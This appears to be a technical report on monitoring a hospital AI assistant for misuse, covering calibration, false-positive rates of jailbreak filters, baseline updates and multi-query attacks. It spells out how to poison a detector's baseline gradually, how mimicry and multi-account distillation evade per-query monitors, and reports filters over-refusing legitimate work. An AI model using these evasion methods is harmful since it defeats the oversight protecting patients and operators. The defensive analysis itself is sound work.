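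With n calibration queries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 queries. With 99 queries, the lowest achievable rate is 1%. If only one person coordinates transplants and asks five questions a day, collecting 999 queries takes about 200 working days, and the job may have changed by then. For half of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches 90% of the attacks in the hospitals' traffic needs a false positive rate of about 0.009%, which would require about 11,000 calibration queries.

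The guarantee also holds only on average across many sets of calibration queries. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an organisation with an "unlucky" set can get too many false positives for as long as it uses that set. With 999 queries and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The true false-positive rate will exceed 0.2% if none of the 999 comes from the highest-scoring 0.2% of legitimate queries. The chance of that is 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about 14%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, but a detector that uses them can miss more attacks.

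Unnoticed attacks among the calibration queries cause the opposite problem. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that they often make the test flag too rarely and miss real outliers. For example, if five of the 999 calibration queries are attacks with very high scores, a new attack that scores slightly lower than all five has a p-value of at least 0.006, and the detector doesn't flag it.

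Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested the method on filters for phishing and spam, using 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and a target false positive rate of 1%. They compared it with an ordinary threshold chosen on a separate set of emails:

| Filter | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false positives | Ordinary threshold: detection | Conformal: false positives | Conformal: detection |
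|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three runs | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

Conformal calibration met the target every time, but GPT-4o then missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. It gave only ten different scores, which left few places to put a threshold, and the nearest one that met the target was much too high. Averaging three runs, with some randomness in the answers, produced more distinct scores and better detection. The LLMZ+ guard rates messages from 0 to 10, so it could have the same problem if it were calibrated this way.

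With 100 calibration emails, BERT's false positive rate averaged 0.6% but varied by about as much from one sample to the next. With 1,000, the variation fell to 0.2 percentage points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 examples, and having people review everything while an organisation collects them.

All of this assumes that future legitimate queries will resemble the calibration queries. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one source of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the false positive rate was 2.1%, double the target. Changes in what clinicians ask would have the same effect in a hospital. If a new disease accounts for 2% of their questions and the detector flags all of those questions, the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%.

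### Whom the detector wrongly flags

A low average false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose emergency staff ask 2% of clinicians' questions but get all the false positives. An overall rate of 0.1% then means a rate of 5% for them, so someone who asks 20 questions a day gets about one false positive a day. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because it controls the rate only for the role as a whole. The hospital could calibrate the detector separately for emergency staff if it has enough of their questions.

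Emergency staff are likely to trigger false positives because their work is unusual in several ways at once. They may ask at 3 a.m. about a patient they have never treated, a drug they rarely use and a ward they don't work on.

New employees ask basic questions that experienced colleagues no longer need to ask, and they have no personal history for comparison. People with unusual duties, such as a clinician who has taken over a budget, may keep being flagged until somebody updates the record. People writing in a second language may choose unusual words or mix languages, which could put their questions further from their colleagues' even when the meaning is the same. The tests described here include no separate error rates for these writers, and Hawkins and colleagues used only English prompts.

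Some harmless prompts resemble attacks. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, call these prompts "false positive traps". They are often forceful but legitimate instructions, and the detector's guidelines give "restore the previous version" as an example of a harmless command. The questions security staff ask to defend a system are also often the ones an attacker would ask. Anthropic says that legitimate penetration testing differs from a real attack in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and the wording of a request can't prove either.

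### False positive rates of deployed filters

The published figures from 2025 and 2026 come mainly from filters for dangerous topics and known kinds of attack, and they count different things.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran an improved version on a month of real traffic without letting it affect the answers. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate was probably slightly lower.

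This is a fairly small drop from the older design, which refused 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison on production traffic. They present it as a large drop from 0.38%, but that figure seems to count conversations, which can contain many queries. The new system's main advantages were that it resisted jailbreaks better and used much less compute.

Le and colleagues work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, which uses their filter on public-service chatbots. The test set had 159 attacks and 770 harmless prompts from real users, including some of the traps. The deployed version caught 87% of the attacks with a precision of 82%, which implies about 30 false positives, or 3.9% of the harmless prompts. The precision is this high only because 17% of the test prompts were attacks. With the hospitals' 10 attacks in 100,000 queries, it would fall to about 0.2%.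 A version using GPT-5.1 had an implied false positive rate of about 0.4%, but it caught only 79% of the attacks and took 4 seconds per prompt instead of 1.5. Because the researchers deliberately included difficult prompts, the false positive rates may be lower in ordinary use.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, is also hard to compare with the others. If a session has 20 queries and each is equally likely to trigger the safeguards, 5% of sessions corresponds to only about 0.26% of queries. According to Kelly on the blog of the software company Waxell, Anthropic said in September 2026 that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards.

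No comparable figure seems to exist for a deployed baseline that distinguishes roles. The closest results come from experiments and are far worse. Role classifiers for SQL wrongly flagged 15% to 19% of queries, and ARBITER blocked about 28% of permitted questions. At 15%, the hospitals would get about 15,000 false alarms a day, so detectors like these couldn't block queries or send every alarm to a person.

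### Alternatives to blocking

A detector with many false positives can still be useful if its response costs legitimate users little. The main options affect people differently:

| Response | Legitimate user | Thief with a stolen password | Dishonest employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Notices nothing | Gets the answer but leaves evidence | Gets the answer but leaves evidence |
| Asking for a reason | Loses a few seconds | Can invent a reason | May be put off by having to lie on the record |
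| Extra authentication | Loses up to a minute | Usually fails | Passes |
| Human review | Waits for minutes or hours | Fails if the reviewer contacts the account's owner | Fails if the reviewer knows the job well |
| Blocking | Gets no answer | Gets no answer but can reword the question | Gets no answer but can reword the question |

Review is the most flexible response to an alarm, but it takes the most time. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 100 alarms a day take about eight hours, which is a full-time job, and 1,000 take about 83 hours.

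Bista and colleagues match the response to the p-value. Their system clears anything above 0.10, sends queries between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest in a way that staff can reverse. These limits would be too strict for the hospitals, because up to 10% of legitimate queries, or 10,000 a day, could need a person's attention. A more practical scheme would be:

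| p-value | Response | Legitimate queries affected each day, at most on average | Calibration queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | Log for later analysis | 1,000 | 99 |
| 0.001 or less | Also ask for a reason or extra authentication | 100 | 999 |
| 0.0001 or less | Also hold for human review | 10 | 9,999 |

A rare role with only a few hundred calibration queries could use logging but not the other two responses.

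The system can also send suspicious queries to a better detector. In the design by Cunningham and colleagues, a first check that used very little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a slower classifier. The first check could make many mistakes because it didn't refuse any queries itself. Out of 100,000 queries, the slower classifier would examine about 5,500 and the system would refuse about 50.

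A system can require extra authentication before anyone asks a suspicious question. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company may send legitimate security work to a less capable model if its automated detectors mistake the work for misuse. Users who verify their identity can avoid some of this rerouting. Individuals in the verification programme must also have a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Customers in the highest tiers can use a model that is less likely to refuse legitimate security work. Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals works similarly, so both companies set strictness by access level, as the hospital would for payroll and its help desk.

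The system should tell users when it has changed its response. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic first planned to secretly reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers to users who seemed to be working on advanced language models. After strong criticism, it switched to visibly passing these requests to a weaker model. In a hospital, a secretly weakened answer about a drug dose could injure a patient. However, telling users also shows attackers which wordings trigger the detector.

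In emergencies, the hospital could answer queries at once, ask for a reason afterwards and have someone review the case the next day. This exception would let some attacks through, so it should cover only records that emergency staff might need, such as allergies and current medicines.

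## How can the record be updated without accepting attacks?

The safest way to update the record is to hold new questions for a while, have a person check them before they are added, and let no single user contribute more than a small share. The organisation also keeps an older, trusted version to compare with and return to. A detector that learns automatically from every question it accepts will adapt to changes in people's work, but an attacker can gradually shift what it accepts with a series of slightly unusual questions.

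### Why a fixed record goes out of date

At the hospital, staff ask new questions when a drug trial starts, a new scanner arrives, or a merger of two wards gives them new duties. Upgrading the assistant can also change what people ask. If the new model can summarise long records, clinicians will start asking for summaries.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured such drift in WildChat, a collection of real prompts that members of the public sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. One of their measures, MAUVE, uses embeddings to compare two sets of texts. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones:

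| Sets of prompts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later periods | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

The further apart two periods were, the more their prompts differed. In a sample the researchers read, later prompts tended to be longer, with explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. People seem to have changed how they asked as they learned what the models could do. A detector might therefore flag a long, detailed question on a subject that clinicians have always asked about. Hospital staff may change their habits less than the public did, since their jobs limit what they ask.

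### One person's work or the whole role's

The comparison between periods combines the effects of new users arriving and existing users changing their habits. A hospital has to separate changes in one person's work from changes across a role. If 40 clinicians ask about a new drug in the same week, the role's work has probably changed, and the questions belong in the role's baseline. If one clinician asks 40 questions about budgets, she may have a new duty, or someone may have stolen her password. Either way, the hospital should keep the questions out of the clinicians' baseline, because adding them would let every other clinician ask about budgets without being flagged. If she has a new duty, the hospital should give her a second role.

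*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such groups of new questions. The system updates a guardrail (a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs) for the security company Sangfor. It measures each conversation's average distance from the 10 most similar training examples. It keeps the conversations whose average distance is above the 99th percentile for the training examples themselves, and groups similar ones. Once a group has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, harmless drift or noise.

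One persistent user could produce all 30 conversations, so the hospital should count people instead. For example, it could require questions from ten different clinicians, and ask a manager to confirm changes to the record for roles with fewer than ten people.

Updating the record also means removing old permissions. Oracle's *Manage SQL Firewall* tells administrators to drop the collection of recorded queries when a user's responsibilities change. Dropping it doesn't affect a policy already in force, so a clinician who moves to the accounts department keeps the old allowlist until someone removes that as well.

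### Adding logged queries to Oracle's allowlist

Violations can surge after a software update or an incomplete capture, according to Oracle's *Gain Insights from SQL Firewall*, which advises administrators to update the policy. In Data Safe, Oracle's security console, the administrator does this as follows:

1. Open the user's firewall policy and its list of allowed statements.
2. Choose "Add from violations".
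3. Filter the log and select the statements to allow.
4. Select "Update".

Administrators can also make the change with commands in the database. Oracle's *DBMS_SQL_FIREWALL* describes one command that adds a single logged statement and another that adds a whole log. Both take effect immediately and give the additions a new version number. Using the second command on a violation log is risky because the log may contain attacks. The command can also add connection details, so an attacker's network address could end up on the trusted list.

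A third option is to record again. The administrator disables the policy, captures the new statements, adds them and turns enforcement back on. While the policy is disabled, the firewall doesn't check that user's queries against it.

A logged violation can be an attack or just a new statement from an authorised user. Before adding one, a reviewer should check:

- that the account's owner sent it, by asking them in person or by phone
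- that the role's entitlement covers the data
- that a known change, such as a software update, explains it
- that it came from a normal address and program
- what else the new entry would allow

The last check is easy to overlook. Because the firewall replaces literal values, approving a query about one patient also approves the same query about every other patient. An assistant's baseline has a similar problem, since storing one question also allows every question close to it.

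### Baseline poisoning

Baseline poisoning means getting malicious queries accepted into a baseline so that later attacks look normal. Suppose a detector stores the average embedding of n past questions. It accepts any question within r of the average, and then includes that question in the average. An attacker wants the answer to a forbidden question that is 3r from the average. The question would pass if the average moved 2r towards it. The attacker therefore sends questions that are r from the current average, in the direction of the forbidden one.

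If the detector keeps all past questions, the first accepted question moves the average by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2) and so on. After i questions, the total is:

shift = r × (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)) ≈ r × ln(1 + i/n)

For a shift of 2r, i must be about n × (e² − 1). With n = 1,000, that is about 6,400 questions.

A detector can adapt faster if it gives each new question a fixed weight of 1/n and reduces the weight of older ones. Each boundary question then moves the average by r/n:

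shift = r × i/n

A shift of 2r now takes only 2,000 questions. The difference grows with the distance:

| Shift needed | Questions if the detector keeps everything | Questions if each has a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove both results in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their logarithm is an upper limit on the shift, so the attacker needs at least the number in the middle column. Keeping everything is safer because each new question shifts the baseline less, but this also means the baseline eventually almost stops following real changes in people's work.

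The calculation assumes that the attacker always knows the average and the radius, can write a question with exactly the embedding they need, and is the only person asking questions. It also assumes that the radius never changes and that the detector learns from accepted questions immediately. These assumptions mostly favour the attacker.

However, a real attack may start much closer to the boundary than 2r. When Kloft and Laskov tested 20 attacks on web servers, the attacker never had to replace more than about 88 of the 250 normal requests in the baseline (35%). In a related measurement, the attacks lay 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary.

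A detector that compares each question with the nearest stored one is far easier to poison, because every accepted question extends the boundary. In the earlier example, clinicians' questions point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees, and a new question passes if it is within 31.8 degrees of one of them, so a forbidden question at 90 degrees is rejected. But if the attacker first asks a question at 50 degrees and then one at 80, both pass and join the baseline. The forbidden question then passes too, because it is only 10 degrees from the question at 80. Averaging the distances to the 10 nearest questions, as Ming and colleagues do, would force the attacker to plant more questions at each step.

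### Limits on any one user's influence

Other people's ordinary questions pull the average back. Suppose the attacker sends a share v of the questions and the detector gives each a fixed weight. The attacker's questions move the average outwards by v × r/n per question on average. If the average has already moved a distance D, everyone else's questions move it back by (1 − v) × D/n. The two effects cancel when:

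D = r × v/(1 − v)

The expected shift never exceeds this distance, however long the attack lasts, assuming that the detector accepts all the legitimate questions and that their average doesn't change. If everyone asks equally often, one of 500 clinicians can move the baseline by about 0.002r, one of 20 by about 0.05r, and one of three by 0.5r. The hospital's only transplant coordinator can move it without limit, because nobody else's questions pull the average back.

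Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on one of the web attacks. It predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

An attacker can raise v by sending more questions, so the hospital should cap how many of each person's questions enter the baseline each week. A cap doesn't stop someone who controls several accounts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* suggests other signs to look for when a system learns from user feedback, such as submissions at fixed intervals or a sudden change within one region. Either could mean that a script is using the accounts.

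### Other safeguards

No other safeguard is enough alone:

| Safeguard | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed admission | The hospital can discard a thief's questions if it discovers the theft in time | New legitimate work keeps triggering flags during the delay |
| Human review | A reviewer can ask why someone needs the information | In a slow attack, each question may look harmless |
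| Trusted reference set | It reveals an update that would admit known forbidden questions | It can miss a kind of attack that it doesn't contain |
| Versioning and rollback | The hospital can undo a bad update | Somebody has to notice the problem and work out when it began |

Kloft and Laskov propose holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, while the system estimates the false positive rate. If the rate is too high, the detector returns to a safe version and stops learning. Poisoning raises this rate because it pushes some legitimate questions outside the boundary, where they no longer pull the average back. If the maximum false positive rate is 0.5%, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can expect to move the average by at most about 0.058r. A day might be enough to notice the false positives, but the hospital may need weeks to discover a stolen password.

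A trusted reference set could contain ordinary clinical questions that every version must accept and accountants' questions that every version must flag. Ming and colleagues run a similar test before each release. Their system normally requires an F1 of at least 0.95 on the new threat and a loss of at most 0.05 on any earlier one. But it measures the loss against the previous version, so small losses could add up over several updates. The hospital should also compare each version with the original. Similarly, a reviewer is more likely to notice a slow attack by comparing this month's baseline with last year's.

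Rollback works only if it removes everything the bad update added. Ming and colleagues train every version from the same starting model, so they can discard a bad one completely. Oracle lets administrators export an allowlist, but importing it merges it with the current list, so the bad additions remain. The administrator has to disable and drop the current list first, or delete the bad entries individually. After any update or rollback, the hospital has to recalibrate the threshold.

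### Guardrails that learn after deployment

Recent systems learn mainly from attacks and mistakes, and their published tests don't cover separate baselines for roles. One of these systems, Sangfor's, automates the rest of the update once staff have confirmed a new threat, which takes about two hours. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of the threat, and the system checks these, keeps 50% to 70%, and retrains the guardrail. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 when people did it by hand. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation because it makes the system hard to poison.

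*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when it receives prompts unlike its training data, and it detected 96% of unfamiliar jailbreaks in its own tests. When Ming and colleagues tried it on a new kind of political misinformation, its F1 score was only 0.19, because the prompts looked ordinary and never triggered an update. A hospital that waits for high anomaly scores before revising its record could overlook misuse worded like ordinary clinical queries.

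Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, turn users' reports of mistakes into written rules about what to allow or refuse. Suppose s reports support a general rule and c contradict it. The system calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's accuracy, which the true accuracy has only a 5% chance of falling below. It uses the rule if this estimate is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the estimate is:

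0.05^(1/(s + 1))

Four reports give 0.549, which is just too low, and five give 0.607. With one contradiction, a rule needs about seven supporting reports.

Kim and colleagues simulated up to ten days of use and measured average F1 on three tests of privacy and harmful behaviour:

| System | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Learning without the evidence requirement | 0.959 | 0.854 |
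| Learning with it | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Requiring a minimum number of reports for each rule has little effect when every report is correct, but it prevents more than half of the damage from wrong ones. However, the wrong reports in the tests were random, while an attacker's would all support the same rule. The system counts each report separately even if they come from the same person, so five false reports from one account might be enough to create a rule. It also makes narrower rules for groups of similar cases with conflicting labels, and these have no minimum number of reports. The hospital could instead require reports from five different people, and more evidence for rules that allow something than for rules that refuse it. Kim and colleagues' system supports separate thresholds for allowing and refusing, but their tests don't show whether this helps.

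### When blocked users stop asking

Many detectors learn only from the questions they accept, so wrongly rejecting some questions can lead them to reject more. Suppose the hospital recalibrates its detector every month to flag the most unusual 1% of questions, but uses only questions that passed the month before. If people's needs stay the same, after 12 calibrations only 0.99¹², or about 89%, of the original questions would still pass.

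Users' reactions hide the problem. A clinician whose questions about a rare disease keep getting blocked may look elsewhere for answers. The detector then seems to have improved because it flags fewer legitimate questions. Meanwhile, the disease gradually disappears from the baseline as old questions expire. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar loop in their system, where the evidence gathered about a rule depends partly on whether the system already uses that rule.

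The hospital can reduce this effect by logging mildly unusual questions instead of blocking them, and by returning confirmed false positives to the calibration set. It should also look for subjects that people suddenly stop asking about. Because the logs can't contain questions that people decided not to type, the hospital should ask staff what they no longer use the assistant for.

### Risks of storing the questions

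The record is a target for thieves because it may reveal which patients have a rare disease, which doctor is unsure about a procedure, or which employee asked about parental leave. Replacing names with placeholders doesn't remove everything that could identify someone. Embeddings need protection too, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct parts of a text from them.

Few people need to read the recorded questions. Oracle's firewall keeps its records in protected system tables, so even a user with the general right to read any table needs a further privilege to open them. At the hospital, a manager could review groups of questions by title, while only a small security team could open individual questions, and the system would log each time they did.

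Deleting old questions limits the damage from a leak but makes the baseline harder to repair. A detector that uses a running average can work without stored questions, but if the hospital later finds that a thief used an account in March, it can't remove the thief's questions from the average unless it kept them. It also needs the original texts if it changes its embedding model, because embeddings from different models usually aren't comparable. As a compromise, the hospital can keep the texts for a few months and then keep only a separate total for each month, so that it can at least remove a whole month. To limit the damage from a leak, it also has to delete every copy of the texts. Oracle's console, for example, can purge violation logs from the database every seven days, but only after saving them in Data Safe.

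Keeping the record also involves monitoring employees, and the law on this varies by country. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. It gives health data extra protection. In Germany, works councils have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. New York State requires private employers that monitor electronic communications to notify new employees in writing.

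Whatever the local law, the hospital should tell staff what it stores and forbid managers from using the record for performance reviews. Junior doctors who expect a manager to read their basic questions may stop asking them. That could harm patients and would leave the baseline without questions the next junior doctor will need to ask.

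## What is missed when every single query looks normal?

A detector that scores queries one at a time misses attacks spread over several queries or several accounts. It also fails to catch people who misuse the assistant while asking only what people in their role normally ask. Scoring sequences of queries catches some of these attacks and comparing accounts catches others, but the published tests are small. Every remedy also hinders some people who use the assistant heavily for honest work.

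### Secrets in combined answers

Suppose the hospital lets human-resources managers see average salaries but not individual ones. A manager asks for the average salary of a team of ten and gets 50,000. The manager then asks for the average without the team's leader and gets 49,000. The ten salaries add up to 500,000 and the other nine to 441,000, so the leader earns 59,000. In general:

one person's salary = n × (average of all n) − (n − 1) × (average of the others)

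Managers often ask for averages, so neither question stands out. A rule that every average must cover at least five people wouldn't stop them, because the two averages cover ten and nine people. Rounding both averages to the nearest 1,000 would help a little, since the leader's salary could then be anywhere from 49,500 to 68,500.

This is a differencing attack. *Privacy Interpretation of Behavioural-based Anomaly Detection Approaches* (Khan, Foley and O'Sullivan, 2020) shows that it also defeats k-anonymity, a rule under which everyone in an answer must share their identifying details, such as age and city, with at least k − 1 others. In the paper's example, a table lists 14 people, and only Simon lives in Rennes. The system rejects a query for the salaries of people in Rennes because only one person matches. But it returns all 14 salaries, without names or cities, and the 13 salaries from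 the other cities. The one salary missing from the second list, 150,000, must be Simon's.

An assistant can reveal secrets this way without any arithmetic. One answer might show that a nurse is away every Tuesday afternoon, and another that the staff addiction clinic opens only on Tuesday afternoons. Together they suggest that the nurse is being treated for addiction, although neither source document contains that information.

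### Staying inside the baseline

A user who knows a role's usual questions can ask only those, a tactic security researchers call mimicry. Insiders know the questions from their own work. A thief with a stolen password may be able to read them in the account's conversation history.

Mimicry limits what an attacker can get. Someone imitating a clinician can ask for patients' test results but not for the hospital's income, unless they first change the record of allowable queries by baseline poisoning. Mimicry is also harder to catch than the attack in ControlNet's synonym test, because a mimic asks about the role's own subjects. In that test, the attacker changed the words but still asked about another role's subjects.

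The clinician who passes test results to a newspaper doesn't need to imitate anyone. If the patient is in the clinician's care, the query itself is normal, so no score based on queries can catch a single theft of this kind.

A normal query can also produce an unusual answer. In one experiment, Khan and colleagues planted 15 privacy violations in a log of database queries, and a detector based on query patterns caught 13. One of the two it missed retrieved the diagnoses of people born in 1920 who lived in Cork. Only one person matched, so the answer revealed that this person had heart disease. The detector ignored the values in queries, and earlier queries had followed the same pattern with other years and cities. A second detector, which checked how many people shared the details in each answer, flagged the query. The hospital could score the answer as well as the question.

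### Scoring runs of queries

The simplest way to score a sequence is to add up the anomaly scores of a user's queries. A method from factory quality control, called CUSUM, keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = previous total + score − allowance

Suppose the threshold for a single query is 5, honest clinicians' queries score 1 on average, and an attacker's score 2. Subtracting an allowance of 1.5 from each score makes the attacker's total rise by about 0.5 per query and reach 10 after about 20 queries, although no single query came near the threshold of 5. An honest clinician's total keeps falling back towards zero. The running total catches someone whose queries are always slightly unusual, but it misses a good mimic, whose queries score 1 like everyone else's.

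Khan and colleagues used a detector that checks the order of queries instead. It replaces the values in each SQL query with a placeholder and stores every run of four consecutive queries from a normal log. A log of six queries, for example, has three such runs: queries 1 to 4, 2 to 5 and 3 to 6. The detector flags any run in a new log that isn't in the store, even if people send each of its four queries every day.

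The researchers tested the detector on part of a well-known census dataset. A program generated the normal log from templates, with questions such as how many people were women or had a bachelor's degree. The researchers then added five people with a unique characteristic or combination of characteristics, and sent a series of queries to work out each one's salary:

| The only person in the database who… | Queries in the attack | Unfamiliar runs of four |
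|---|---|---|
| was a postdoctoral researcher | 7 | 5 |
| came from Malaysia | 9 | 7 |
| came from Spain and was 33 | 17 | 19 |
| came from Singapore and was 32 | 13 | 15 |
| came from Singapore and was an academic | 10 | 13 |

(A run can include queries from before or after the attack, so some attacks have more unfamiliar runs than queries.)

The detector flagged all five attacks, but Khan and colleagues give no false positive rate for this test, and false positives are the method's main risk. If people used 20 query patterns in any order, there would be 20⁴, or 160,000, possible runs of four. A log of 10,000 queries contains fewer than 10,000 of these runs, so most harmless runs would look new. People's real habits are more regular than that, but probably less regular than a program's.

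Questions in English have far more than 20 patterns. The hospital would have to group them by intent and then look for unusual runs of intents. With 100 intents there are 100 million possible runs of four, so the hospital would probably have to use runs of two or three, or estimate how likely each run is instead of requiring an exact match.

### Scoring whole conversations

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, built a detector for company assistants that looks for a user who gradually narrows down a secret. For each conversation, it measures:

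- how unlikely each question is compared with typical requests
- how similar each question is to the one before it
- whether the questions contain words or patterns common in known attacks
- whether the model refused to answer, or quoted an internal document that the user hadn't asked about

A classifier combines these features. The researchers trained it on harmless and malicious conversations that they had made up themselves, and compared it with a simple rule that looks for suspicious phrases and frequent refusals:

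| Detector | Attacks caught at 10% false positives | Attacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 60% | 40% |
| Balashov and colleagues' classifier | 90% | 75% |

The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 96% at 5% false positives but doesn't explain why the results table gives 75%. The lower figure is safer for planning.

In a simulation, the researchers also cut off the assistant's access to internal documents for the rest of the conversation once the classifier's confidence passed a threshold. The assistant could then answer only from general knowledge. The restriction greatly reduced successful attacks, but false alarms interrupted some legitimate users.

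Those interruptions would be frequent in a hospital. If the hospital group's 100,000 daily queries come in conversations of 20, a false positive rate of 5% would cut off the documents in about 250 of the 5,000 conversations each day. Clinicians with difficult cases would probably be affected most. Balashov and colleagues treat a series of closely related questions as a warning sign because genuine users often jump between topics, but a clinician working through a diagnosis also asks closely related questions.

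An attacker can also start a new conversation, which resets any score that covers only one conversation. The hospital could carry the score over between conversations, but it would still miss two employees who each ask half of the questions.

### Extraction spread over thousands of accounts

The largest known cases of this kind involve extracting a model's capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them to train their own models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that this took weeks to months (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). If it took between one and three months, the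 average account sent 7 to 22 requests a day, about as many as a busy clinician sends.

Companies have since described more campaigns. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and mentions that Google also reported on such attacks earlier in the year. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes one against OpenAI in July. The averages per account differ enormously:

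| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 850 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | about 2 |

Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to stand out individually. Moonshot's were not, and their questions were real. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded questions from people who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A detector that reads only the questions has nothing to find in this traffic, because ordinary people wrote them for ordinary reasons. (Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi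 K3 model by distillation.)

The requests to OpenAI were different because they shared a recognisable pattern for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. A filter could catch each of these requests on its own, but the pattern also helped link accounts. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, several times the number of users in the two-day peak.

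### Signals that appear only across accounts

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Many honest customers might write something similar, but in an extraction campaign, variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 honest accounts sends a prompt like this on a given day. One account that does so is hardly suspicious. But if 400 out of 5,000 accounts do, coincidence is practically impossible, because only about five should. Comparing accounts lets the provider see this even if each account sends the prompt only once.

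Other signals come from how the accounts behave. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It is normal for one person to switch to a new model, but when thousands of accounts with similar prompts switch together, it suggests that somebody controls them all.

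To hide these signals, the attackers often buy access from proxy services, which resell Claude through many accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. If nine out of ten requests on an account come from ordinary customers, the account's average request looks ordinary. The provider therefore has to compare individual requests across accounts, not just each account's overall behaviour.

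The hospital can look for similar signals within its own staff. Suppose 60 clinicians each ask one question about a famous patient, but only eight of them are treating that patient. No clinician has done anything unusual, but the total for this patient is far too high. To detect this, the hospital has to log a protected code for each patient, because a placeholder such as PERSON_1 doesn't show that the 60 questions concern the same person.

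### Disclosure budgets

A disclosure budget limits what a user can learn from all their answers together. Differential privacy is a version with a mathematical guarantee. The system adds random noise to each numerical answer, and each answer uses up part of a fixed budget. With a common method, called the Laplace mechanism, the average size of the noise is:

noise = the most one person can change the answer / the budget spent on it

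Suppose salaries lie between 0 and 100,000, and each average uses a budget of 1. One person can change the average of ten salaries by up to 10,000, so the noise averages 10,000. The differencing calculation multiplies this noise by about ten, so the estimate of the team leader's salary is off by about 150,000 on average. The noise protects the leader's salary, but it also makes the team's average almost useless.

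The noise is much smaller for large groups, averaging only 100 for 1,000 employees. But if a total budget of 1 is split equally across 20 such questions, the noise rises to 2,000 for each. An analyst who asks many questions therefore gets either less accurate answers or, once the budget runs out, none. Khan and colleagues regard this as a serious barrier to data analysis and looked into anomaly detection partly because it sets no limit on the number of queries.

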